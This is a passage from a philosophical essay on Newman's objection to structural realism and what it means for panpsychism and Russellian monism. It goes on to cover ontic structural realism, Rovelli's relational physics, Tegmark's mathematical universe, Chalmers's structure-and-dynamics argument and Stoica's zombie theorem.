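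Russellian monists can accept that we know some relations. Alter and Nagasawa define structure by specific relations, those of space, time and cause, so Newman's theorem doesn't apply to their definition. Someone who knows that two events are close together, and that one caused the other, still hasn't learned what either is in itself, and the monist's argument requires only this.

### Counting only natural relations

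In 1983 David Lewis proposed that some relations are more natural than others, and that only natural ones count when we ask what structure the world has. "Is the next planet out from" seems natural, while "linked" does not. The claim that the four planets form a ring would then no longer be automatically true, and astronomers could look for evidence against it. Kleiner traces the use of this solution in the study of consciousness to Chalmers, who takes it from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and concludes that any description of the world must start with at least one ingredient from outside logic.

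Frigg and Votsis list two difficulties with restricting the relations to natural ones. Scientists have often revised their ideas about which kinds are natural. And if telling natural relations from unnatural ones requires non-structural knowledge, then anyone who uses the distinction has given up the view that we know only structure. *Ramsey Equivalence* (2019) argues that the restriction would not help Ramsey sentences, because they would still fail to capture a theory's structural content.

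Kleiner raises a further objection about experience. A mathematical relation is a set of ordered tuples, and nobody experiences colours as members of ordered tuples. Mathematics is a way of describing what people feel. So before we can say that experiences stand in a natural relation, we need to explain what in an experience the mathematical relation corresponds to.

### Adding intrinsic natures

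Some philosophers think Newman's argument supports panpsychism. William Seager, whom Kleiner quotes, finds it "very satisfying" that the argument for intrinsic natures provides exactly what is needed to avoid Newman's problem. Brüntrup (2011), in *Panpsychism and Structural Realism*, reasons that if objects had no intrinsic natures, nothing about them would ground some relations and exclude others, so every system of relations that mathematics allows would be as good as any other. He argues that the qualities of experience are the only properties we know of that are intrinsic in the right way.

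Newman asked how much we convey by saying that some relation has a given structure, and this answers a different question. Suppose every electron has an intrinsic nature that nobody knows. Saying that some relation gives electrons the structure W would convey no more than it would if they had no such nature. And someone who understands "is heavier than" can make a substantial claim about two stones without knowing the intrinsic nature of either. Intrinsic natures also determine only some relations. The colours of two balls may determine how alike they look, but not how far apart they are, and distance matters far more to physicists. Seager and Brüntrup may have other good reasons to believe in intrinsic natures, but Newman's theorem does not require such natures.

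### Redefining "the structure of experience"

A scientist who says that the hues form a circle, or more generally that the structure of experience is E, faces Newman's problem too. Kleiner explains that such a claim usually means that the elements of E are qualities and a relation of the kind E specifies exists among them. By Newman's theorem, this amounts to a claim about how many qualities there are. People can avoid the problem by pointing, as in "I mean the likeness you feel between these two". They can't do this with animals or language models, so the problem is worse for theories meant to cover any system, such as Tononi's integrated information theory.

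Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, note that researchers usually accept a structure as belonging to experience if its elements correspond to qualities and its axioms hold. Incompatible structures can meet this standard. For the hues red, yellow, green and blue, a ring with green opposite red and a ring with yellow opposite red both meet it. If a set of distances between colours meets it, so do the same distances multiplied by any positive number. A researcher can establish all this without examining any experience.

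Their own definition rests on changes from one experience to another. It uses the word "aspect" for anything a person feels in an experience, such as a quality. Some aspects belong to several others together, as the felt likeness of red and yellow belongs to that pair. For a relation R between two things, the definition goes as follows:

- A *variation* is a change from one experience to another, together with a record of which aspect replaced which.
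- A variation *preserves* R for a pair if R holds of the pair before the change and of its replacements afterwards.
- A variation *changes* an aspect for a pair if the aspect belongs to the pair before the change but doesn't belong to its replacements afterwards.
- An aspect is an *R-aspect* if, for every variation and every pair that R connects, the variation changes the aspect exactly when it fails to preserve R.

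A structure is a structure of conscious experience if its elements are aspects of experience and each of its relations has an R-aspect. An R-aspect is something people feel that lasts as long as the relation does and disappears when the relation does.

To see how this works, put the four hues on a circle in the order red, yellow, green, blue, and let R be "is next to". Suppose that neighbouring hues feel akin and opposite ones don't. Imagine a display of four patches, one of each hue, in which each hue then gives way to one of the four. There are 24 ways to do this, counting the one that leaves everything alone. Eight of them turn every neighbouring pair into a neighbouring pair. These are the circle's symmetries, or automorphisms:

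- four turns of the circle, by nothing, a quarter, a half or three quarters;
- two flips that swap one opposite pair, either red with green or yellow with blue, and leave the other two hues alone;
- two flips that swap neighbours, either red with yellow and green with blue, or red with blue and yellow with green.

After any of these changes, every pair that felt akin is replaced by a pair that also feels akin. Each of the other sixteen changes turns two of the four neighbouring pairs into opposites. Swapping only yellow and green, for example, replaces red and yellow with red and green, which do not feel akin. So felt kinship is an R-aspect for this circle.

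The rival ring has the order red, green, yellow, blue. Newman's theorem guarantees that a relation with this structure exists. But for the ring to be a structure of experience, some feeling would have to belong to each neighboring pair (red with green, green with yellow, yellow with blue, and blue with red) and not to red with yellow or green with blue. Presumably nobody has such a feeling, but we can find out only by examining people's experiences.

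Kleiner explains why simpler repairs fail. If we required only that some felt relation exist for each mathematical one, felt kinship could justify any ring. Requiring the two relations to connect the same number of things doesn't help much, because "next to" and "opposite" both connect two.

### When there are no symmetries

Kleiner and Ludwig argue that two incompatible structures can't both pass their test, because some symmetry of one will not be a symmetry of the other. This is true of the rival rings, but not of every structure. In one of their own examples, people compare coloured chips with a reference chip. Suppose the reference is red, and people find orange most similar to it, then yellow, then green. Of the six ways to rearrange these three colours, only the one that leaves them all in place preserves this ranking. The same is true of the other five possible rankings, including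 the reverse. Someone who knew only the symmetries therefore couldn't tell the right ranking from a wrong one.

Kleiner admits that once a structure has no symmetry left, adding more structure doesn't alter the set of changes that preserve it, so a test based on symmetries can't detect the addition. He suggests that mathematicians might find a finer tool, such as symmetries of parts of a structure. Alternatively, he defends the limitation. He proves that, under the definition, a relation that no change preserves can't have a felt counterpart, and he thinks this is right because a structure has meaning only to the extent that variations can probe it.

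The proof in Kleiner's second response does not rule out similarity rankings, and the response would be hard to accept if it did, since people plainly find that orange is more like red than green is. The proof covers only relations that no change preserves even for a single pair, and some changes do preserve a similarity ranking for a pair. If a display of yellow and orange chips changes to one of green and yellow, the first chip is still less similar to red than the second, and still feels so. The definition covers changes like this one as well as reshuffles of the whole set. Applied pair by pair, it comes close to requiring a feeling that belongs to exactly the pairs that the relation connects. That requirement can distinguish one ranking from another. It can also distinguish "next to" from "opposite" on the circle of hues, which symmetries alone can't do, because both relations have the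 same eight symmetries.

On this reading, the definition works because it refers to relations that people already feel, and Kleiner suggests that it might separate real relations from fictitious ones. It resembles Russell's remedy, applied where it is easiest to accept that we have direct knowledge. Under this definition, "the hues form a ring" is a substantial claim about what people feel.

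## Whether relations need things with a nature of their own

Newman's theorem is about how much we convey by saying that things stand in some relation or other. It leaves open whether those things need a nature apart from their relations. Panpsychists usually assume that they do, because they propose that experience is what has the structure physicists describe. If nothing needs to have that structure, experience isn't needed for this role.

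### Leibniz's argument

Leibniz held that every relational property rests on intrinsic ones. For example, one melon is larger than another because of the size each one has.

Distance is a hard case for Leibniz, since what two balls are like doesn't determine how far apart they are. His answer starts from the view that the world consists of simple substances called monads. As Brüntrup explains in *Panpsychism and Structural Realism*, he gave each monad a point of view and built space out of what the monads perceive, so distances rest on something inside the monads. Most philosophers don't want to go that far. David Lewis, for instance, took distances to be basic relations among points and held that everything else follows from them and the qualities at each point.

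This leaves open a weaker claim than Leibniz's, that whatever stands in a relation must have some nature of its own, even if that nature doesn't determine all its relations. Chalmers's picture of physics as a "giant causal flux" makes this claim tempting, because a world of only causing and being caused would seem to lack both substance and qualities.

Brüntrup supports the weaker claim with an example from the philosophers John Haugeland and Gregg Rosenberg. A rook in chess is whatever moves as rooks move, and the rules define each piece by what it may do to the others, so the definitions are circular. People can still play chess because lumps of wood stand in for the pieces. Rosenberg thinks that any such circular system needs something outside it as a carrier. Molecules carry the system that biologists describe, and the states of a computer's hardware carry a simulation. Brüntrup asks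 what carries the system of mass, charge and force, and calls this the ultimate carrier problem. Goff also uses chess in *Putting Consciousness First*, comparing a physicist to a player who doesn't know what the pieces are made of.

The rook example is persuasive partly because we already know that the rules of chess are abstract and that wood exists as well. It is less clear that the physical world is like a set of rules that needs pieces. Brüntrup's argument also requires the series of carriers to stop somewhere, and he points out that physicists have reason to believe in a smallest length. But a smallest length would only mean that nothing is smaller, and whatever had that size might still consist only of relations.

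### Structure without things underneath

The philosophers James Ladyman, Don Ross and Steven French think that the relations physics describes don't need things with a nature of their own. Their view, ontic structural realism, grew out of a puzzle about how discarded theories can still make correct predictions. In the 1820s the physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in a solid ether. Physicists no longer believe in this ether, but they still use his formulas, which correctly predict that a surface of ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that hits it head-on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) traces the modern debate to the philosopher John Worrall, who concluded in 1989 that we should believe what a successful theory implies about structure and suspend judgement about the rest.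 In 1998 Ladyman went further and argued that there may be nothing beyond structure.

Konstantinou (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Relations & Objections to Ontic Structural Realism*, quotes Ladyman and Ross's slogan: "There are no things. Structure is all there is." They still think tables are real. French and Ladyman (2003), in *Remodelling structural realism*, propose to reconceive objects in structural terms. A wave gives some idea of how this might work. It is only a pattern in the water, but a surfer can predict what it will do and plan around it. For these philosophers, structure also includes what can and must happen, so they don't treat a relation as a list of the things it connects. Ladyman therefore thinks that Newman's theorem doesn't undermine their view.

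Part of their case comes from the statistics of quantum particles. Suppose two particles can each be in state L or state R, which have the same energy. If the particles were like coins, there would be four equally likely arrangements (LL, LR, RL and RR), and the two would share a state half the time. But two photons share a state two thirds of the time, because LR and RL count as one arrangement. Similarly, if a bank account holds two pounds, there is no fact about which pound is which.

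French himself, with the physicist and philosopher Michael Redhead, showed in 1988 that this doesn't force us to give up individual particles. We could say that each photon is an individual and that the missing arrangement never occurs. But then each photon would need a bare "thisness" that no experiment could reveal. Structural realists reply that if we can't tell from physics whether particles are individuals, we should believe only in the structure that both accounts share.

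Entanglement is a harder problem for Leibniz. Two electrons can be in a joint state, called the singlet state, in which measurements of their spins along the same axis always give opposite results. Each electron alone has an even chance of giving "up" along any axis. Two unrelated electrons from a source that produces spins at random also each have an even chance of giving "up" along any axis, but their results are opposite only half the time. The quantum description of each electron by itself is the same in both cases, but the relation between the two electrons is different. Dorato, in *Rovelli's relational quantum mechanics, monism and quantum becoming* (2013), concludes that the things related don't fix the relations.

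The philosopher Simon Saunders instead uses the relation to count the things. An electron in the singlet state has the opposite spin to its partner, and nothing can have the opposite spin to itself, so there must be two electrons. Critics object that a relation can't hold between two things unless they are already distinct.

The argument from relativity is about points of space and time. If we take any solution of Einstein's equations for gravity and smoothly shift all the matter and the gravitational field on to different points, the result is also a solution, and no observation could distinguish it from the original. We can confine the shift to one small region and leave everything outside it unchanged. If each point has an identity of its own, the two solutions describe different worlds, and the equations together with all the facts outside the region don't determine which of them is real.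 The philosophers John Earman and John Norton drew attention to this problem in 1987. One way out is to say that a point is only its place in the pattern of relations, so that the two solutions describe the same world.

The standard objection is that there can't be relations without things that are related. The philosopher Michael Esfeld agrees, but denies that those things must have intrinsic properties. On his view, objects and relations are equally basic, and everything true of an object concerns its relations to others. Saunders, and Ladyman and Ross, consider the possibility that whatever stands in a relation is itself a structure, and so on without end. Ladyman and Ross also distrust the intuition behind the objection. According to a review of their book *Every Thing Must Go* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, they see no reason to expect human intuitions about such questions to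 be correct.

The physics seems to me to count heavily against Leibniz's own claim, but much less against the weaker one. The photons and the points of space may lack individual identity, but a thing can lack that and still have a quality. Two photons could share one intrinsic nature even if there is no fact about which photon is which. A panpsychist could also ascribe natures to fields instead of particles, and at least one philosopher, Philipp Berghofer, has argued that quantum fields do have intrinsic properties.

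### Rovelli on perspectives

Rovelli's argument depends on his interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a thing has its variable properties only relative to other things, as it does its speed. If a woman walks forward at one metre per second in a train moving at thirty, her speed is one metre per second relative to the carriage and thirty-one relative to the track. Vidotto (2022), in *The relational ontology of contemporary physics*, uses speed to illustrate this and adds that the universe as a whole can't have a speed.

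Suppose Alice measures an electron's spin and gets "up". Relative to Alice, the spin is up. Bob, who hasn't yet interacted with either of them, describes Alice and the electron as an entangled pair, and relative to him there is no result. Some other interpretations also make results relative to observers, but they count only people or other large, sentient beings as observers. For Rovelli, any physical system can be an observer, so an electron's spin can have a value relative to another electron.

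Rovelli concludes in his 2021 paper that the relational side of physics partly vindicates panpsychism, because something like the perspectival character of consciousness is universal. Adlam (2024), in *The Combination Problem for Relational Quantum Mechanics*, quotes him calling this "a very mild form of panpsychism" and warning that there is "nothing specifically psychic or mental" in such relations. Rovelli thinks the same physics undermines the motives for stronger forms of panpsychism. His reasoning is presumably that panpsychists want to supply what physics leaves out, namely what things are in themselves, but that physics has not left anything of that kind out if things have no nature of their own.

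Even if every property physicists have discovered is relational, it doesn't follow that all properties are. Physicists learn about things by interacting with them, so they would find only properties that show up in interactions, whether or not there were others. Rovelli could reasonably reply that we shouldn't believe in properties for which there is no evidence, but panpsychists think our awareness of our own experience is evidence of non-relational properties. As the science writer George Musser remarks in a passage quoted in Closer to Truth's *Rovelli's Relational Physics*, physics may well be relational, but subjective experience doesn't seem to be. The two sides therefore disagree even about whether all known properties are relational.

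The argument also covers only some properties. In his *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), Rovelli denies that things have non-relational *contingent* properties, meaning those that could have been otherwise, such as position or the direction of spin. An electron's charge, however, is the same relative to Alice, Bob and everything else. Goff looks for intrinsic natures in charge and mass. To include these properties, Rovelli would need the older argument that charge is only a disposition to affect other things. Russellian monists agree that physicists describe charge only as a disposition, but they take this as a reason to look for something more.

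Vidotto accepts that rivals to the relational interpretation of quantum mechanics are coherent, including pilot-wave theory, in which particles have definite positions at all times. She prefers the relational interpretation because it fits the rest of modern physics. In quantum field theory, for example, different detectors can count different numbers of particles in the same state of the field. That is a reasonable argument, but someone who prefers pilot-wave theory need not accept Rovelli's conclusion about panpsychism.

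Goff himself replies that "perspective" is ambiguous. Saying that a creature has a perspective sometimes means that there is something it is like to be that creature. In Rovelli's physics, the word means only that the theory describes systems in relation to one another. A system could have a perspective in this second sense and feel nothing. Goff compares the proposal with earlier attempts to explain experience by saying that a device is "sensitive" to red, when this means only that it responds to red things. He adds that even if Rovelli had explained why experiences belong to somebody, their qualities would remain unexplained.

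One of Adlam's examples supports Goff. For some entangled pairs, the relational interpretation seems to give one particle two incompatible facts about the other, such as a definite spin along the vertical axis and a definite spin along a horizontal one. No person ever observes this. Adlam thinks it isn't a problem for particles, since an "observer" here needn't know or experience anything. But then having a perspective requires much less than having a point of view. She also points out that Rovelli still has to explain how facts relative to particles connect to facts relative to a person, which resembles a problem that panpsychists have with tiny experiences.

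Rovelli answers in his 2026 essay that subjectivity is just a special case of a perspective. He argues that "red" is the name of the process we undergo when we see red, and that we no more have to explain why it looks red than why a cat looks like a cat. If so, something must distinguish subjectivity from other perspectives, since he doesn't suggest that one electron feels anything about another. He leaves the question of what distinguishes it to the study of the brain and body.

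### A world made of mathematics

The physicist Max Tegmark goes further than most structural realists. His Mathematical Universe Hypothesis, as Konstantinou quotes it, is that "Our external physical reality is a mathematical structure". Tegmark starts from the assumption that the world exists independently of humans. A complete description of it should then make sense to any intelligence, so it can't rely on words like "particle" that people understand from everyday life. Removing all such words leaves only abstract elements and the relations among them, which form a mathematical structure. The world is isomorphic to this structure, and Tegmark holds that two isomorphic structures are one and the same.

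The block on a spring and the electrical circuit are two different things with equations of the same form, but they are not a good counterexample to the last step. We can tell them apart by how they affect their surroundings, and the whole world has no surroundings. A better test is a pair of imaginary worlds that Brüntrup takes from the philosopher Peter Unger. In one, particles move about in empty space. In the other, matter fills all of space except for tiny bubbles of vacuum, which move exactly as the particles do. Brüntrup thinks a purely structural description misses an important difference between these worlds. A structural realist can reply that we imagine a difference only because we picture the matter as solid and the vacuum as clear, and that these pictures come from our own experience of seeing and touching. The two sides disagree about whether matter itself has any such quality.

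In *Idealism, or Something Near Enough*, Schneider raises a difficulty for physicalists in general, though it is most acute for Tegmark. A cup of cappuccino is bitter and warm because of its atoms. Atoms consist of particles, which are ripples in quantum fields, and physicists specify the fields mathematically. Philosophers usually hold that mathematical objects are outside space and time, never change and cause nothing. If these objects help to make the basic physical things what they are, Schneider asks why those things aren't abstract too, and how anything abstract could warm a hand.

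Her own view is that mathematics merely describes the universe, but she thinks physicalists have trouble explaining how. If they say that mathematics is a useful story, the story depends on human minds, which physicalists want to explain by means of physics. They might follow the philosopher Hartry Field, who rewrote Newton's theory of gravitation to refer to points and regions of space and time instead of numbers, but space and time aren't fundamental in leading theories of quantum gravity. If they accept that abstract objects exist alongside concrete ones, they believe in two kinds of thing, which is what they criticise dualists for.

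I don't think that Schneider's argument troubles someone who merely uses mathematics to describe things.

A room at 21 degrees Celsius is also at 69.8 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is part of the room. Saunders makes a similar point on behalf of ontic structural realists, who can hold that mathematics describes the world's structure without the structure itself being mathematical. Tegmark can't say this, because he holds that the structure is mathematical. To the objection that mathematical structures don't change, he could reply that time is one of the dimensions of his structure, so the whole never changes although its parts differ from one moment to the next, as the scenes of a finished film do. He also holds that every mathematical structure exists physically, so he doesn't need to explain what made ours concrete. This commits him to an enormous number of other universes.

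Ladyman and Ross take neither course, and argue that nobody can explain what makes the world's structure physical and not mathematical. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objects that "if there is no non-structure, there is no structure either". He thinks that if everything is structure, the word no longer contrasts with anything, and the view is just ordinary scientific realism under another name. Brüntrup argues that a structure without carriers would be a purely mathematical object, and that concrete things could not emerge from it, just as experience could not emerge from matter that had none.

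### Which structures are experiences?

If structure is all there is, experience can't be the hidden nature of the things that have the structure. Anyone who accepts this and still believes in experience has to say that experiences are structures. They then have to explain which structures are experiences, rather than what must be added to a structure to produce experience.

The block and the circuit go through the same pattern of changes, so if a pattern of changes were enough for an experience, either both would have it or neither would. Someone who wants to treat them differently has to specify which other relations matter, such as the causal relations among the parts. Overlapping structures raise another problem. A brain contains billions of slightly smaller structures, each leaving out a different nerve cell. If the whole brain's structure is an experience, it is hard to see why these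 very similar ones aren't, yet a person seems to have one experience at a time. A theory of consciousness needs a rule for choosing among them, and integrated information theory, on which experience is a kind of causal structure, includes one.

Brüntrup thinks the problem of consciousness is hardest for a structural realist, because the gap between relations and felt qualities is so wide. He concludes that structural realism is a real challenge to panpsychism but not a fatal one, and he admits that nobody else has a widely accepted solution to the problem. The philosopher Randall Dipert, who proposed that the world is a vast graph of points and connections, wrote that there seemed to be no place for minds in "these cold graphs" unless the points were pure feelings. He called this idea wild and possibly irresponsible speculation, and it would also give the points a nature of their own.

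Goff's panpsychism sharply divides intrinsic from structural properties, and Prentner, in *Dr Goff, Tear Down This Wall!*, suspects that this division is a "dualism in disguise". A structural realist avoids this problem. Panpsychists answer that one property can have both sides, so that charge is a form of experience and physicists describe what it does. But according to Goff and Moran, in *Is Consciousness Everywhere?*, Alyssa Ney argues that claims about physics and the nature of matter don't give panpsychists enough support. The arguments about relations partly support her view. Even if things must have natures of their own, the examples of the rook and the melons give no reason to think that those natures are felt. To show that they are, panpsychists need a separate argument that no structure, however complicated, could be an experience.

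## The argument that structure and dynamics do not add up to experience

Chalmers has an argument that no structure, however complicated, could add up to an experience. In *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (2002), he directs it at people who accept that physics doesn't explain experience now but expect that it will. The philosopher Thomas Nagel, for example, compared us to the earliest Greek philosophers, who couldn't have understood how matter could be energy. Chalmers thinks the hope is mistaken, and argues from three premises:

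- Any physical description, now or in the future, gives only the structure and dynamics of what it describes.
- Whatever follows from facts about structure and dynamics is itself a fact about structure and dynamics.
- Facts about what experience is like are not of that kind.

If these are true, nobody could work out what an experience is like from even a complete physical description. The argument therefore counts only against the claim that a physical description entails the experience. Chalmers thinks that anyone who built a brain with the right physical properties would inevitably produce the corresponding experience, so he accepts that a physical description tracks experience in the actual world.

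The premise about physical description extends structuralism about physics to future theories. Relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new laws, and Chalmers expects later theories to do the same, because physicists postulate new properties to explain what things do. He allows two exceptions, both of which would explain things by more than structure and dynamics. Physicists might treat consciousness as a basic ingredient, or a complete physics might include the intrinsic natures that today's physics leaves out.

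Chalmers cites the successes of science to support the premise about what follows from structure and dynamics. A physicist who knew the position and speed of every molecule in a pan of water could deduce that the water will boil, although no single molecule boils. Boiling may be surprising, but it consists in how the molecules move. The same goes for chemistry and biology.

Someone might try to get from physics to experience through an intermediate step, such as representation. Perhaps physics explains how a brain represents a tomato as red, and representing it as red explains the experience. Chalmers replies that "represent" has two meanings. In one, a sorting machine that picks out ripe tomatoes represents redness because it responds to redness. Physics can explain that response, but it doesn't follow that the machine sees red. In the other, representing red means that something looks red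 to somebody. That kind of representation involves experience, but physics hasn't explained it.

### Mary and the zombies

Chalmers supports the premise about experience with two thought experiments. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn a new fact, which is what seeing red is like. The philosopher C. D. Broad had made a similar point in 1925 about an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill, who knows all about the atoms of ammonia but can't deduce its smell. A near counterpart to Mary in real life was Knut Nordby, a Norwegian biologist who had no cones in his retinas and studied the physiology of colour vision.

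In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious person but without experience. A zombie drinking coffee would still wince, say "a bit burnt" and reach for the milk. Almost nobody believes zombies exist. The argument is that we can imagine a whole world of them without contradiction, that what we can coherently imagine in this way is possible, and that experience must therefore be something over and above the physical. Saul Kripke made the point by saying that after creating the physical world, God would have had more work to do to add experience.

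Chalmers's three premises explain why both stories are persuasive. Mary's lessons contain only structure and dynamics, so she can deduce only more structure and dynamics. A description of the zombie world can leave out experience without contradicting itself, because nothing in the description of structure implies experience. No such story works for water, because Mary could work out from the complete physical facts which stuff fills the lakes, freezes in winter and dissolves salt, and we can't coherently imagine a physically identical world without water. However, Chalmers relies on Mary to show that facts about experience aren't structural, so the argument isn't independent evidence that she would learn something. It does give a reason to think that better science lessons wouldn't help her.

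Panpsychists need to distinguish two kinds of duplicate. A zombie duplicates everything physical about a person. A *structural zombie* duplicates only the structure and dynamics, just as the electrical circuit shares only the form of its equation with the block on a spring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a structural zombie world as one without consciousness that has all the structural features of ours and nothing beyond what those features require. If matter has an intrinsic nature that physicists don't describe, a full zombie would have it, but a structural zombie might not. Russellian physicalists, who think this nature is physical, can say that people who seem to imagine a zombie are really imagining a structural one. Chalmers concludes only that either materialism is false or some view of the Russellian family is true.

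### What counts as structural

In *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism*, Stoljar defends the hope that physicists will one day describe properties different in kind from those they know now, and that these will explain experience without the need for a special class of intrinsic natures. If Chalmers is right, physics cannot explain experience this way. Stoljar replies that, on each definition of "structure", at least one premise of Chalmers's argument fails.

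Suppose that a structural fact is a fact about a relation. Then facts about structure do imply facts of another kind. If three points are three, four and five metres apart, the triangle they form has a right angle. The distances are relations between points, but having a right angle is a property of one thing, the triangle. Stoljar adds that some facts about experience are relational, such as the fact that this pain is more intense than that one. (There is also a trivial counterexample, which he sets aside. From "the cup is full" it follows that either the cup is full or the coffee tastes bitter.)

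The philosopher Torin Alter defends a more careful version. He holds that all physical truths are *purely* structural, that purely structural truths imply only other purely structural truths, and that some truths about consciousness are not purely structural. He can accept that comparing two pains involves a relation, because the comparison is also about how the pains feel, so it isn't purely structural. His conclusion needs only one truth that Mary couldn't deduce. Stoljar objects that "the Earth is heavier than the Moon" isn't purely about a relation either, since it is also about the physical world. By that standard, physical truths aren't purely structural.

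Alter can answer with the definition that he and Nagasawa proposed, in terms of space, time and causal laws. Being heavier then counts as structural. Chalmers later gave a similar definition, on which a truth is structural if we can state it as a Ramsey sentence whose remaining terms are logical, mathematical, or about space, time and laws of nature.

This definition raises the question of what spatial words mean. Chalmers has suggested that they pick out whatever normally causes our experiences of space. But if "two metres apart" means something about what causes certain experiences, then some truths about distance imply that there are experiences, and the argument fails on its own terms. Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers have both raised this objection. Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, replies that a small change to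 the premise avoids the problem, and that the change isn't ad hoc. One could, for instance, set aside the truths about experience that follow from the definitions of spatial words, and claim that no others follow. The bitterness of coffee doesn't seem to follow from the fact that something causes people to experience distances. Stoljar doubts that we can separate spatial experience from the rest, since almost any experience seems to include some sense of place or time.

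The alternative is to define space by its causal and mathematical role alone. Stoljar then imagines someone who knows every truth of this thin kind about the world before life began. She would know that one thing has some property, that another thing has another property, and that a law connects the two properties, but she wouldn't know that a volcano had erupted. This is close to Newman's objection to Russell. If we remove from physics every word that we understand by other means, too little remains for it to be physics. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, likewise accepts that Alter's version is valid and denies that all physical truths are purely structural.

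Pereboom's distinction gives a third definition, on which a structural fact is any fact that doesn't concern absolutely intrinsic properties. This deals with the triangle example, because the triangle's right angle is only relatively intrinsic, like the roundness of a ball. But the argument now requires that experience involve absolutely intrinsic properties. Stoljar's example is feeling as if one is touching velvet, which may be an intrinsic property of the person. He thinks it is an open question whether this property is absolutely intrinsic or results from relations among the person's parts, as the shape of a brain may.

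Pereboom has offered two reasons for thinking that such feelings are absolutely intrinsic. One, which he no longer relies on, is that introspection presents them as simple. Stoljar answers that nobody can tell just by introspecting that a property doesn't depend on anything else. The other is that we can conceive of all the relations existing without the feeling. Stoljar replies that we can coherently conceive of this only if the feeling doesn't consist of relations, which is the point at issue. His reply is also a problem for anyone who finds the zombie argument persuasive, because if we don't know whether feeling velvet consists of relations, we don't know whether a structural duplicate could lack it.

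Lewtas (2014), in *Physicalism and the Intrinsic Nature of Consciousness*, objects that Chalmers's premises are about explanation, so they can support a conclusion only about the limits of physical explanation, not of nature. Lewtas instead argues directly about properties. The physical world, as physicalists must understand it, consists entirely of extrinsic properties. Conscious experience has some intrinsic properties, and these don't reduce to extrinsic ones, so physicalism is false. This argument avoids the step from what we can deduce to what exists, but Stoljar's question stays open because Lewtas still has to show that the way velvet feels doesn't reduce to relations.

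Stoljar's triangle example refutes the claim that relations imply only relations, but a better, wider definition of structure repairs the claim. It is harder to show that the quality of an experience isn't itself structural in this wider sense.

### Functionalists, illusionists and a posteriori physicalists

Functionalists think structure and dynamics do add up to experience. For them, an experience is just a state with a certain role, such as letting a person tell red things from green ones, remember them and talk about them, so explaining the role fully explains the experience. On this view Mary already knows every fact about seeing red, and at most gains an ability when she leaves the room, perhaps to recognise red by sight. Functionalists can keep all three grades of capture, because they think a complete physical description entails what every experience is like.

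Their favourite comparison is with life. The philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines a vitalist who insists that, even after biologists have explained growth, metabolism and reproduction, there is still a "hard problem" of life itself. We now think such a vitalist would be confused. Chalmers replies that actual vitalists mostly wanted an explanation of growth and reproduction, and doubted that physics could supply one. Broad, a vitalist, held that being alive simply means behaving in certain ways, but he didn't think this about smelling ammonia. The comparison shows that people can be wrong about what physics will explain, but not that experience is a functional role.

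Illusionists, including Dennett and the philosopher Keith Frankish, accept that a quality seems to be left over but deny that one is. On their view, scientists have to explain why the coffee drinker is convinced that no description could convey the bitterness. If scientists can explain this conviction by what happens in the brain, they needn't explain the quality as well, and the physical description entails everything that is really there, including the conviction. Illusionists claim none of the three grades for the leftover quality, because they think there is nothing for a description to track, match or entail.

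An obvious objection is that if the coffee seems bitter to someone, that is already an experience. Dennett treats "seeming" as a tendency to react and to report, which Chalmers thinks assumes the conclusion. Chalmers grants that if we could explain people's reports, observing others would no longer give us a reason to believe in a further quality, but he thinks each of us would still have a reason from our own case. He admits that the dispute then comes down to an intuition he can't support by argument. He also thinks that functionalists and philosophers who deny that consciousness exists agree about the facts, and differ only over whether to use the word "conscious" for functional roles.

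A posteriori physicalists accept that Mary doesn't know what red looks like and can't deduce it, but they deny that she has anything non-physical to discover. Nobody could have worked out by thought alone that water is H₂O, yet there is no possible world in which it is something else. Likewise, seeing red may be a certain brain state, although nobody could deduce this from the concepts. On this view, zombies are imaginable but impossible. A posteriori physicalists therefore give up entailment but keep tracking in every possible case, and they can also keep matching.

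Chalmers objects that water is different. A person who knew all the physical facts could deduce that water is H₂O by working out what fills the lakes. On the a posteriori physicalist's view, the link between brain states and experiences can't be deduced from anything. Elsewhere in science, links like that are fundamental laws, and laws connect distinct things. Chalmers says that calling the link an identity is "more akin to theft than to honest toil". We can also explain why it seemed that water might not have been H₂O, since we were imagining some other clear liquid in the lakes. We can't say that someone who imagines pain without the brain state is imagining something that merely feels like pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain.

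Philosophers have replied in several ways. David Papineau holds that identities don't need explaining. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker deny that even the facts about water follow from the physical facts by reasoning alone. Brian Loar proposes that we think about our experiences by recognising them, as in "that feeling again", so we can think of one brain state in two ways without being able to deduce that both thoughts are about the same state. Chalmers thinks these replies fail, but he calls this a key area of debate. Whoever is right, the rule that matches brain states to tastes still has to come from outside the physical description, like the laboratory's key to its random codes, and a posteriori physicalists and dualists agree on this.

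### Stoica's theorem

In *Asking physics about physicalism, zombies, and consciousness*, the physicist Ovidiu Cristinel Stoica (2024) argues from the mathematics of physics, without appealing to intuition, that zombies exist. He defines physicalism as the thesis that any two systems with the same structure and dynamics are alike in every relevant respect, including how conscious they are. He also bars physicalists from appealing to the nature of whatever has the structure.

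Stoica describes a physical system by its possible states, a law for how they change, and a set of observables, which are quantities such as position. The same state can look quite different when we choose different observables. The block on a spring gives a simple case. With ω equal to 10, a physicist normally describes the block by its distance x from the resting place and its velocity v. She could use these quantities instead:

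X = v/10 and V = −10x

X changes at the rate V, and V changes at the rate −100X, so the new quantities obey the same law as x and v. When the block passes its resting place moving right at 0.3 metres per second, x is 0 and v is 0.3, but X is 0.03 and V is 0. These are the values x and v would have if the block were momentarily still, three centimetres to the right of its resting place. Nothing in the equation determines whether x or X is the real position.

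The actual state of the universe includes a woman who remembers that there is a table in the corner of her kitchen. Another possible state contains an exact copy of her brain, with the same memory, but no table there. Stoica argues that some change of observables, which preserves the laws, gives the actual state the form of this other one. So the actual universe, described in the new quantities, contains a structure identical to her brain in a kitchen without the table. If structure were enough to make an observer, this structure would be an observer too.

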